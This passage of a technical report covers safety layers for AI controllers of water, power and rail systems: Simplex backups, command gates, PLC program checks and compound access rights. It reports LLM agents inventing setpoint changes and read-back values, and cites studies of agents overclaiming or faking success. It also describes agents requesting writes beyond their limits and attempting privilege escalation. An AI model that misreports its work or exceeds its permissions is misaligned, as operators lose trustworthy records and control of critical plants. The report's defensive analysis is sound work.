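Slower checks or slower equipment lower the threshold because they leave less time for any fallback. Checking every 10 minutes would lower it to 374 cm. If a crew needed 40 minutes to reach and close the valve by hand, the threshold would be 318 cm, even with a check every minute. All these figures assume that the measured level is correct.

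So far, the backup only prevents an overflow, which makes the tank fail-safe. To be fail-operational, the tank also needs a lower limit. Suppose the town's minimum service requires 100 cm of water, the level falls by at most 1 cm a minute, and the valve takes 3 minutes to open. The module must also switch to the backup at 104 cm, which leaves the AI in control between 104 and 392 cm.

The lower limit is useful only if the backup can pump water in as fast as the town uses it. With one working pump, as in the earlier example, the tank runs dry from any starting level, so the recoverable set is empty until the town reduces its demand.

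Most plants have several variables that affect each other, so engineers can't find the recoverable set by subtraction. Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function that is negative in every unsafe state and, once positive, never falls below zero while the backup is in control. For the tank, the function could be the space left below 400 cm minus the water that will still enter while the valve closes. The decision module predicts the function's value one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less.

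Damare and colleagues applied this to a microgrid, a small local network of generators and customers. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar unit, and the backup was a droop controller, a simple proportional rule that power engineers have long used. In tests on an industry-standard real-time simulator rather than a physical grid, the system stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

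### Returning control to the AI

When the water level in the tank has fallen back to 391.9 cm, the backup could return control to the AI. But if the AI starts filling the tank again, the module will shut the valve a minute later. The valve could then open and close all evening, which would wear it out and disturb the pressure in the main.

The usual solution is to return control at a lower threshold than the one that triggers the switch, which engineers call hysteresis. If the AI regains control only once the level falls to 380 cm, it then takes at least 6 minutes for the level to reach 392 cm.

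Damare and colleagues return control to the AI when the safety margin would last for a set number of checks at the plant's current rate of change. In their proof, a poor choice of that number can't make the plant unsafe, because the condition for switching to the backup still applies. They could have guaranteed that the margin would last that long by assuming the fastest possible change, but that might leave the backup in control longer than necessary.

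These rules check whether the plant has recovered, but not whether the AI has. An AI with a persistent fault could fill the tank to 392 cm, lose control to the backup, regain it at 380 cm and repeat the mistake indefinitely. To limit this, a utility could allow, say, two automatic returns a day and then require an operator to approve the next one.

### What a cautious threshold costs

The margin takes up only 8 cm of the tank's height. Some of that is usually unnecessary, because the calculation assumes the fastest possible rise. If the level normally rises by 0.5 cm a minute, it will stop at about 393.5 cm after a switch at 392 cm. In other systems, caution can prevent the AI from doing much of its job. Malik (2026) found in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* that methods focused only on safety were overly conservative, while learned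 controllers without a safety layer were brittle under stress.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in a driving simulator. In the older design they started from, a simple, verifiable laser-based detector stops the car if the AI has missed an obstacle, but it can't tell which lane the obstacle is in. In the new design, the detector also uses the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries, and the car eases off the throttle instead of stopping for obstacles in the next lane.

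The researchers made the AI fail to detect a parked obstacle in the next lane and ran each version 10 times. The car finished its route in 1 run with the older safety layer, 7 with the new one and all 10 with neither, and it never hit anything. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a safety layer. Both safety layers prevented every crash, but the car never finished the route with either.

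In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent its constraints to the AI's planner so that the planner could try again before the car had to stop. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. This may be a better model for public utilities, because the AI keeps running the service within the safety layer's limits.

Letting the safety layer use information from the AI is risky, and certification standards normally forbid it. Bansal and colleagues show that the original guarantee survives if the borrowed function is independent of the one that the safety layer protects. The guarantee covers only missed obstacles, and it assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. If lane detection fails as well, the new design is more dangerous than the old one. The failure probabilities are

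older design: f₁

new design: f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

where f₁ is the chance that the lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the chance that an unprotected obstacle fault does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The researchers call the extra risk marginal, but that depends on the numbers. With f₁ at 0.3, f₂ at 0.9 and f₃ at 0.4, the probability rises from 30% to about 55%. In their simulated car, one neural network produced both the lane and obstacle estimates, so a single fault could plausibly affect both.

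A water utility could do something similar by raising the switching threshold from 392 to 396 cm when the AI forecasts that the tank level will rise by only 1 cm a minute. If the level instead rises by 2 cm a minute, the tank can overflow. The model that made the bad forecast may well also be the one controlling the filling of the tank, in which case the independence condition would not hold.

### Tests on physical machines

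In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) describe two working systems they built. In each, a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, divided a single chip into two isolated domains. One domain contained the neural network, and the other contained the backup, the safety monitor and the connection to the motors, so the network could move the machine only through the protected domain. Three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

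The first machine was a pendulum that has to balance upright on a rotating arm. The backup was a linear controller, and the monitor calculated an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The backup took over when the index reached 1, and the neural network got control back when it fell to 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the neural network began to lose control of it, and the backup brought it back to balance.

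The monitor checked the current state without predicting the next one. In the tank example, this would mean switching at 394 cm instead of 392. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because the timing was tight and their estimate of the recoverable set was already cautious. No failure of this kind occurred in their experiments.

The pendulum's controller had to respond every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for a larger model. The monitor also checks whether the network's outputs arrive on time and can switch to the backup when they don't.

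The second machine was a rover that drove through a 20-metre corridor course. Its safety layer limited the speed near walls and obstacles, and stopped the rover if it got too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the layer triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

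The pendulum's backup did the same job as the neural network, which is the kind of backup a power grid or water main needs. The rover's backup could only slow or stop the vehicle. Each backup shared a chip with the AI, so a hardware fault could disable both the AI and its backup.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried using two backups for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. One backup drove slowly and could recover from more states, while the other was faster and usually returned to the path sooner. The main controller could keep control as long as at least one backup could recover. They calculated the recoverable sets in advance for different curves, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. As the robot drove, the decision module selected the sets that matched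 the curve ahead.

They first ran 1,000 simulations of each of four setups, using the same equations of motion as in the safety calculation. They reversed the main controller's steering for 3 seconds, and the robot always stayed within 1 metre. With both backups available, the main controller could drift slightly farther before losing control, 0.44 metres on average compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres with only one.

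The researchers then added wheel slip and sensor noise in a more detailed simulator and finally tested a physical robot. The table gives the largest deviation in any configuration. The last two columns are for circular paths.

| How far ahead the module looked | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
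| 10 steps | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A one-step lookahead was enough in the simple simulation, but on the physical robot, only a 15-step lookahead kept every configuration within the limit. With a 10-step lookahead, the robot broke the limit three times. All three violations happened when both backups were available and control switched directly to the faster one. The second backup therefore gave the main controller slightly more freedom but also added a way to fail.

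In the last test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot around an urban track. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in all three runs, and the network needed about one brief intervention per run. The module looked 12 steps ahead, fewer than the 15 that had worked in every earlier configuration. The module's calculations took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, within a 50-millisecond cycle.

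A water tank is much more predictable than a moving robot, but an engineer who has proved a threshold safe should still test it on the physical plant, because the proof depends on the accuracy of its model. If the tank in the example also needed 15 checks of look-ahead instead of one, its threshold would fall from 392 to 364 cm.

### From one loop to a whole network

A verified backup is easiest to find for a single control loop. For a tank with one level and a valve, the backup's rule fits on a page. An AI that dispatches a power grid sets the output of dozens of generators at once, and a safe backup has to keep every transmission line between them within its limits.

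Grid operators already use an idea similar to the recoverable set. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes planning studies that remove one component, allow prescribed corrective actions, and then remove another. A grid that passes can survive those failures. But the studies cover only a list of credible failures, and an AI could bring the grid into a state that nobody thought to include.

Recent designs for grid AI include a fallback, but they don't prove that it can always recover. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) simulated an AI that sets the output of 48 generators on a 140-bus model of the grid in north-eastern North America. If the AI's proposed outputs fail the safety checks, conventional generation control takes over, which has the advantage of being familiar to operators. However, the dynamic check looks only one second ahead and treats the grid as a single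 machine, so it can't detect oscillations between regions.

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), the fallback is an optimiser that finds the cheapest action within the modelled limits of a local grid. It takes over when the AI's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, set so that the fallback covers a chosen share of the critical cases in the calibration data. This trigger could catch an unfamiliar situation before the grid gets close to a limit, but it will miss cases where the AI is confident and wrong. The optimiser also plans for only one period, so if the network has batteries, it could empty them in the afternoon to save money and leave nothing for the evening peak.

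Rail scheduling is harder still. Stopping the trains prevents a collision, but it doesn't restore the timetable. On a single-track line, an AI could send trains in both directions until every passing loop is full and no train can move forward. A simple backup that follows the timetable could not resolve this, so the decision module would have to switch to the backup several moves before the line blocks. If 20 trains can occupy any of 50 track sections, one train to a section, there are about 10³² arrangements, too many for engineers to check one by one. They could use a cautious rule, such as always keeping one passing loop free, but this would also forbid many safe schedules and reduce the number of trains the line can carry.

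Another approach is to check the backup's plan during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a separate school of thought, in which the system can always return to the last safe plan it computed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such a design is safe and demonstrate it on groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. This design could let a grid or railway use a complex optimiser as its backup, but the checks still need an accurate model of the network and must finish in time.

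Each part of a network could also have its own Simplex design, though *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that adapting Simplex in this way is not trivial. The paper uses contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others meet stated assumptions. Suppose two pumping stations share a power line that can supply 600 kW, and each station's backup starts a 400 kW emergency pump. Each backup works when engineers test it alone. If the same bad AI update affects both stations, both pumps start, the load reaches 800 kW, and the line trips. A contract that limits each station to 300 kW would prevent this, but the emergency pumps would then need to be smaller.

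Telecommunications companies have a similar problem, because several AI controllers may manage the same mobile network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) surveyed the field and found no general method for keeping the decisions of different controllers compatible as the network changes. In its example, one AI decides to switch off a radio carrier to save energy while traffic is low. The decision passes its check, but before it takes effect, another AI predicts a rise in traffic and asks for more capacity. Both decisions were reasonable, but switching off the carrier is no longer safe.

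Belter and Głąbowski propose a layer that records the assumptions behind each decision and checks them again before execution. If the assumptions no longer hold, the layer can change, delay or reject the action. In the example, it would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off. They present this as an initial model, not a working system. They leave open how to rank controllers with goals that are hard to compare, and how to discover all the assumptions behind a neural network's decision. Some of the controllers work on cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so the checks have to be very fast. Dispatch decisions for water and rail usually allow more time.

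For now, utilities would probably do better to use Simplex on each local loop and let a network-wide AI choose only setpoints that those loops can handle. In the tank example, the AI could choose any level between 120 and 380 cm, and the decision module at the station would still switch to the backup at 104 or 392 cm. This would not protect the shared power line, so the utility would also have to test what happens when several backups start together.

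## Checks on each command before it is written

A gate restricts the AI to setpoints that the local loops can handle. It receives each proposed write, runs a fixed series of checks that the AI cannot alter, and then either writes the value to the controller or refuses it. Joo and Kim put a gate like this between their LLM agents and the air-drying plant in Korea. Most of its checks are simple comparisons that would work just as well for a water main.

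### One setpoint change from start to finish

Suppose an AI proposes raising the pressure setpoint at the pumping station from 5.0 to 5.1 bar. The table lists the checks in the order Joo and Kim's gate applies them, with illustrative limits for the station.

| Check | Limit at the pumping station | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed list | The AI may change only the pressure setpoint | The AI names the wrong setpoint, such as the chlorine dose |
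| Permitted range | 4.0 to 7.0 bar | A misplaced decimal point turns 5.1 into 51 |
| Recent human write | No AI change within 60 minutes of an operator's change | The AI undoes an operator's correction |
| Absolute limits | 3.5 to 7.5 bar for any automated change | Someone has set the permitted range too wide |
| Step size | At most 0.2 bar | The setpoint jumps from one end of the range to the other |
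| Hourly change | At most 0.4 bar in total | The AI makes many small changes in quick succession |
| Cumulative change | At most 0.6 bar from the last value an engineer approved | The setpoint drifts slowly in one direction |
| Waiting time | At least 15 minutes between changes | The AI reacts before its last change has taken effect |

If nobody has changed the setpoint recently, the proposal passes every check.

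The list of allowed commands probably does the most to limit damage, because it determines how much of the control state the AI can change. In *OperAItor* (2026), a design for LLM agents that respond to faults in a simulated chemical process, the agent has a fixed set of commands and may put at most three in a plan. It can't retune controllers, change protection thresholds or bypass the safety system. *IndustriConnect* (2026), a set of adapters that connect AI assistants to industrial equipment, has a much coarser check. It uses an on/off setting to enable writes, with no separate permission for each operation.

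The check for recent human writes matters most when an operator has information the AI lacks. An operator might lower the pressure to 4.2 bar while a crew repairs a leaking pipe, and an AI that has only the pressure reading would try to raise it again. Under the limit in the table, the check would stop protecting the crew after an hour, even if the repair takes three hours. It would be safer to let the operator block the AI's changes until the repair is finished.

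The right waiting time depends on how quickly the process responds. In the Korean plant, the temperature of the test chamber has a time constant of about 3 hours, the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a change. After 10 minutes, only about 5% of the effect is visible. An AI that judged the result at that point would probably conclude that its change had been too small and make another. For wastewater plants, *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) suggests at most one recommendation an hour, with conventional controllers keeping final control over setpoints and limits on how fast values may change and how long they must be held.

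Some of these checks don't apply to device commands. A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so a limit on step size can't make the command to open it safer. For commands like this, the gate has to rely more on predicting their effect on the network.

### A drift made of small steps

The cumulative limit is needed because an AI can reach a bad setpoint through a series of small changes. Suppose a pressure sensor on the far side of town is failing and reads a little lower every half hour. The AI responds to each lower reading by raising the setpoint 0.1 bar, starting at 22:00.

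| Time | Proposed setpoint | Step | Change in the past hour | Distance from 5.0 bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 5.1 bar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Accepted |
| 22:30 | 5.2 bar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Accepted |
| 23:00 | 5.3 bar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Accepted |
| 23:30 | 5.4 bar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Accepted |
| 00:00 | 5.5 bar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| 00:30 | 5.6 bar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Accepted |
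| 01:00 | 5.7 bar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Refused |

Every step is half the permitted size, the hourly change is half its limit, and the AI waits twice as long as it has to. Without the cumulative limit, the setpoint would reach 7.0 bar at 07:30. Holding that pressure all night could burst old pipes, but the utility can't prevent this by narrowing the permitted range if it needs 7.0 bar on days of very high demand.

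The condition for the cumulative limit is

|s_new − s₀| ≤ D

where s_new is the proposed setpoint, s₀ the baseline and D the largest permitted distance, here 0.6 bar. The limit is only as good as the rule for changing s₀. If the gate reset the baseline to the current setpoint every midnight, the AI could move the pressure by 0.6 bar a day and reach 7.0 bar on the fourth day. An engineer should therefore approve each new baseline.

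This condition also misses an AI that keeps switching the setpoint between 5.0 and 5.2 bar, because the setpoint never moves far from the baseline. The hourly limit adds up movement in both directions, so it catches some of this switching, but it would still allow two switches an hour. A daily limit on total movement would be stricter, but it would also restrict useful adjustments.

### Writing, reading back and recording

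After a command passes the checks, the gate writes the value, reads it back from the controller and records the result. The PLC at the pumping station stores pressure as a number from 0 to 32,767, where 32,767 represents 10 bar, so 5.1 bar is stored as 16,711. If the gate reads back a different number, the message may have been lost, the PLC may have rejected the value, or another program may have overwritten it.

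A read-back can match the requested value even when the PLC is using a different one. Suppose a sensor has a range of 10 bar, but an engineer configures the gate for 16. The gate converts 5.1 bar to 10,444, which the PLC interprets as 3.2 bar. When the gate reads the number back, it applies the same wrong range and gets 5.1 bar again. Comparing the result with the operator's display would reveal the error if the display uses its own conversion. Even a correct read-back shows only what the PLC has stored, not whether the pumps have responded.

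The record should include refused commands as well as accepted ones. The gate also needs the record to enforce the hourly and cumulative limits. If a restart erases it, the gate can no longer determine how far the AI has moved the setpoint. The gate should then refuse further AI changes until it has restored the record or an engineer has set a new baseline.

These checks don't help if commands can reach the PLC by another route. Automation World's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* includes checking values from the operator's screen in the PLC as well as at the screen. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, says that engineers often assume a PLC's inputs stay within physical limits, which isn't true of setpoints and timers. The PLC could sensibly enforce fixed limits, which would then apply to every sender, while the gate handles checks that depend on past commands.

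### Fourteen runs on a working plant

Joo and Kim's live runs are useful evidence because they used real equipment. The plant supplies dry air to a test chamber using a commercial drying unit, air handler and chiller. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 ± 0.3 °C.

The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. The researchers told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn these from the gate's refusals. Software prompted the agent every 10 minutes to continue, stopped the run after five refusals in a row, and restored the original setpoint at the end.

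All eight dew-point runs reached the band, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In one, the agent raised the humidity setpoint by one percentage point, to 6%, then cut it to 5.5% as the dew point neared the top of the band. Four of the six temperature runs reached their band, after about an hour. The other two started with the chamber unusually warm from daytime experiments. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the target was achievable.

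The gate received 61 commands and refused 25 of them. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one exceeded the step limit. No setpoint changed during the runs except through the gate.

The gate's 25 refusals are not a count of accidents prevented. Eleven of the 15 commands refused for targeting the wrong setpoint tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's written guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. These commands were reasonable engineering, but the run didn't allow them. An agent that knew its limits in advance might also have received far fewer refusals. The nine refusals for cumulative change are more worrying, because in one run the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit.

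The runs provide little evidence about the other checks. None of the 25 refusals came from the permitted-range or waiting-time checks, and nobody else changed the plant's settings during a run, so the check for recent human writes had none to detect.

They also can't establish how safe the accepted commands were in general. Even if none of the 36 accepted commands was harmful, the true rate of harmful ones could be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. That calculation treats the commands as independent, but several came from the same run, so the upper limit may be higher. There was only one plant, and it responds slowly enough for a person to notice a mistake and correct it. The same checks could run on a power grid, but an operator there might have only seconds to correct a bad command that passed them.

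*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) gives a second example, from a machine that coats X-ray mirrors with thin layers of material. An LLM agent writes the recipes, and the machine's existing control software limits what the agent can do. Nobody has tested these limits against a deliberate attack. They also contain no model of the coating process, so they can't show whether a permitted recipe will make a good mirror. A gate at the pumping station has the same weakness, because 5.1 bar passes every check whether or not the town needs that pressure.

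### Why the record should not come from the AI

In at least four of the 14 Korean runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its responses described five changes, four of them with read-back values. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not changed and attributed the difference to the plant.

An operator who relied on those responses might have sent a technician to find out why a working controller was not responding to commands. The gate also has to read the setpoint itself, because an agent can invent read-back values, as this one did. If the gate had counted changes from the values the agent reported, it could have used up the cumulative allowance even though the setpoint had not moved.

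Joo and Kim used LLM judges to check the agents' factual claims against the evidence the agents had at the time. The share of unsupported claims in a run was 24% to 68% for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model that carried out most of the runs, and 4% to 19% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn.

False reports of this kind also occur outside industrial plants. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 12 models by having them review sets of files, then comparing their final reports with logs of what they had opened. In 68% of runs, the agents left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

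*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly signalled the failure, and was lower when it did. A gate should therefore return an explicit refusal with the reason and the current setpoint, never an empty reply.

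Checking each command can't help when the agent never sends one. In two of the Korean runs, the software put the plant's current readings in every prompt and asked again if the agent answered without using a tool. Unsupported claims fell to between 31% and 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs. That is still far too many for the agent's account to serve as the plant's record.

Independent checking may also change how agents report their results. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents falsely claimed success in 3% of cases where an independent process could verify their actions, compared with 44% to 52% of cases where none could. The tasks differed in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole gap.

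### Changes to the controller program

A setpoint gate is designed to limit numbers, but a change to the controller program can alter how the plant responds to every later command and can remove any limits stored in the PLC.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US bodies, describes a case in which attackers did this by loading an altered program into a PLC. The altered program kept the existing logic for downstream equipment but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. The advisory also describes program changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that systems could become unsafe without any warning to operators. These attacks were deliberate, but a badly written AI program could have the same effect by accident. At the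 pumping station, the gate would not refuse anything, because the setpoint would still read 5.0 bar.

A new program therefore needs different checks. The simplest is compilation, which translates the program into a form the controller can run. It catches misspelled names and mismatched data types, but a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a coking refinery. The program had to output 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. An LLM's draft compiled but used one value for both. When a test run simulated low flow, the program returned 2,500 instead of 500, and the agent corrected it.

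SemaPLC, the system that ran this test, requires an LLM agent to complete a series of checks. The agent reviews its program against the written requirements, compiles it, and runs it with chosen inputs. The system accepts the program only if its logs show that the current version has met every required criterion. Any change to the program invalidates all earlier results, because even a small edit can affect several checks. The agent has two repair attempts for each check, and if the check still fails, the system reports the task as incomplete. Before delivery, the system also confirms that the file is identical to the one last compiled.

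Tu and colleagues measured the effect of adding these checks one at a time on 65 tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They scored correct behaviour by how often the program's outputs matched those of a hidden reference program.

| Checks in use | Programs that compiled | Correct behaviour (out of 100) | Model requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 8.9 |
| Requirements review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 14.6 |
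| Review and compilation | 83.1% | 43.7 | 25.5 |
| Review, compilation and test runs | 84.6% | 54.1 | 47.8 |

Adding the test runs barely changed how many programs compiled, but raised the score for correct behaviour by more than 10 points. With all the checks in place, almost a quarter of the outputs still had wrong values. Most of these errors appeared when a measurement went beyond its normal limits, which is when a utility most needs the program to be right. The score excludes alarm and fault outputs, so it can't show whether an AI has broken an alarm.

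The robot maker KUKA has built SemaPLC into its engineering software, with a reported average reduction of 45% in development time on its internal projects. This saving is a good reason to adopt such tools, but it doesn't measure how safe the resulting programs are.

### Formal checks and simulated plants

Tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. A formal check instead searches a mathematical model of the program for any state that breaks a stated rule, such as "the pump never runs while the inlet valve is closed".

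Formal checks are thorough when they finish, but they often don't. Tu and colleagues applied them to 32 programs that contained timers, and all 174 checks were inconclusive. This seriously limits their use in water and rail systems, where timers keep a pump from restarting too soon or a crossing from opening too early. A gate should treat an inconclusive result as a failure, and the engineer then needs other evidence.

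A faulty program can also pass a formal check if the rules it is checked against are wrong. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that had to hand an object to a receiver. The LLM system that wrote it misinterpreted a sensor and made the program wait for confirmation of receipt before releasing the object. The system made the same mistake in the rules for the formal check, so the program passed. In the simulated plant, the receiver couldn't confirm receipt until the program released the object, so both waited indefinitely. An engineer who writes the rules separately is more likely to catch such a mistake.

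PLCWorld found this error because it simulates the equipment as well as the program. In this closed-loop testing, the program's outputs move the simulated devices in each control cycle, and the devices' new positions determine the next sensor readings. This can reveal, for example, that a program waits a fixed time for a gripper to close and then raises the lift, even if the gripper is slow and hasn't yet picked anything up. A pumping station would have a similar problem if its program started a pump before a slow valve had opened.

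Kim and colleagues tested LLM-written programs on 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without feedback, they succeeded in 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 25% of the hard ones. The hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment or space, as two pumping stations might share a power line. Giving the programs twice as long to finish raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by little more than one percentage point, so slowness alone doesn't explain most of the failures. Newer models may do better.

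Kim and colleagues also tested an adapted version of SemaPLC with GPT-5.5. Of its 100 programs, 89 passed SemaPLC's own checks. In the simulated plant, those 89 programs completed the task in 58% of cases and broke a safety rule in 20%. Across all the tasks, the SemaPLC version succeeded in 55% of cases, compared with 61% when GPT-5.5 wrote the programs directly. This difference could be due to chance.

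This seems to contradict Tu and colleagues, who found that the checks helped a great deal. The results probably differ because SemaPLC's test runs set inputs and check outputs, whereas in PLCWorld the equipment responds to the program, sometimes late. The adaptation may also have performed worse than the original. For a utility, the safest conclusion is that a program should pass a closed-loop test on a model of the actual plant. PLCWorld can't provide this test because its tasks come from manufacturing and nobody has compared its simulated equipment with physical machines.

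### Deployment and the key switch

Even a well-tested program should not be loaded onto a PLC automatically. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* describes a PLC programming agent with four levels of access. At the advisory level, it can only answer questions. At the code level, it displays a program when the engineer asks for one. At the compile level, the engineer starts the compiler and receives any error messages. At the deployment level, the engineer must explicitly confirm before the program goes to the PLC.

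The researchers demonstrated this on a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs, and have yet to evaluate it quantitatively. They had to explain the machine's layout to the model, because the list of inputs and outputs didn't show where things were. In the published example, the engineer deploys the program as soon as it compiles. That is reasonable for a disc sorter, where a mistake puts a disc in the wrong box, but a program for chlorine dosing should also have to pass a closed-loop test between compilation and deployment.

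The physical key switch enforces the deployment step without relying on software. In the "Run" position, it blocks remote changes to the program but still allows the setpoint changes that the control room needs to make every day. The FBI and its partners repeat NIST's advice to keep the switch in "Run". They add that engineers should check the program before turning the key back to "Run", because the switch would otherwise lock any malicious program in place.

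Checking means comparing the program in the PLC with a known good copy, which is a read-back for programs. Engineers can automate part of this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the program that almost certainly changes if the program does. Regular comparison also helps to detect tampering. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) covers attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states in July 2026, whose effects included flooding and loss of pressure. At least one organisation reported altered programs after noticing differences between its sites.

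AI could make the key switch harder to use properly. If a tool produces a slightly better pump program every week, someone has to visit each station every week to turn the key, and the utility may be tempted to leave the switches in the remote position. It would be better to collect the improvements and load them a few times a year. Because someone has to turn the key at the station, the utility also can't count on loading a new program during an emergency. If the crew needs 25 minutes to reach the station and the tank will be too low in 30, the fallback program has to be in the PLC already.

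## Who is allowed to write, and who must approve

The gate at the pumping station accepts a change from 5.0 to 5.1 bar because the new value is harmless. Apart from the allowed list, none of its checks depends on who proposes the change. The operator on duty, a visiting contractor and a billing clerk with an AI assistant could all propose 5.1 bar and get the same result. A plant has to decide separately whether a value is acceptable and whether someone has the authority to make the change.

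Permissions are harder to enforce when one AI works for many people. Suppose a water utility gives its AI assistant an account that can change setpoints, and a contractor who is only allowed to view readings asks the assistant to lower the pressure. If the control system checks only the assistant's account, it will accept the change even though the contractor wasn't authorized to make it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

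### Combining the rights of the person and the agent

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe how Microsoft deals with this problem in running its cloud networks. Every request from an AI agent carries a compound identity, which combines the person who delegated the task, the agent itself and the context, such as the incident that prompted the request. The agent has only the rights that all of them share:

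R = R_person ∩ R_agent ∩ R_context

For example, suppose an operator is allowed to change the pressure at stations A and B, the agent is allowed to change it at B and C, and the current work order covers only B. The agent can then change the pressure only at B when it works for that operator. If it works for a contractor with no write permission, it can't change anything.

The system checks these rights in five layers. The last column shows what each layer might look like at a water utility.

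| Layer | Example from Microsoft's design | Water utility equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The user must belong to a security group | The user must work in water operations |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the device gateway | It may use the pump controls but not chlorine dosing |
| Function | It may read a device's details but not change its configuration | It may change the pressure setpoint but not the operating mode |
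| Parameter | It may not name a production environment | It may name only stations in the eastern district |
| Context | It may act only during an incident, on at most 10 devices | It may act only under an open work order, at one station |

Any layer can refuse a request, and the system also refuses anything the policy doesn't mention. The parameter layer matches text patterns, so it can't express a condition such as "only if the second pump is running". The gate's limits on range and rate of change are still necessary.

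The engineers responsible for each tool write its policy, and a reviewer has to approve any change. When Microsoft moved from central control to this arrangement, the median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Pump engineers probably know better than an IT department which pump settings are dangerous, although Malik and colleagues warn that such teams may not have enough security expertise. The engineers must keep the policy where the agent cannot edit it, because otherwise the agent could grant itself any permission.

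### Agents that read and playbooks that write

In Microsoft's design, an AI agent can't directly change a network device, even when the person it works for can. It can write to some less critical systems, such as office tools, but it has to hand device changes to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have already written, reviewed and tested. The playbook has its own narrow write permissions.

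A playbook for changing pumps might check that the standby pump is available, start it, wait until it is delivering water and only then stop the first pump. The AI could still run this playbook at the wrong time or at the wrong station, but it couldn't stop the first pump too early. Engineers can thoroughly test 60 playbooks, but not every sequence of commands an LLM might produce. However, playbooks cover only situations that someone foresaw. A utility should first create playbooks for the writes that its minimum service depends on.

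Riskier operations need more authority. Agents have standing permission to read. Configuration changes need temporary permission, which lasts at most eight hours, and agents can use it only through a playbook. Several people must approve each write to a production system, and an agent can't start the request.

Malik and colleagues report eight months of use with more than 20 agents. The system recorded no unauthorised writes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It added an average of 3.2 milliseconds to each request and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two refusals a day at about 450 agent operations daily. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permissions, much as the agents at the Korean drying plant repeatedly named setpoints they weren't supposed to change.

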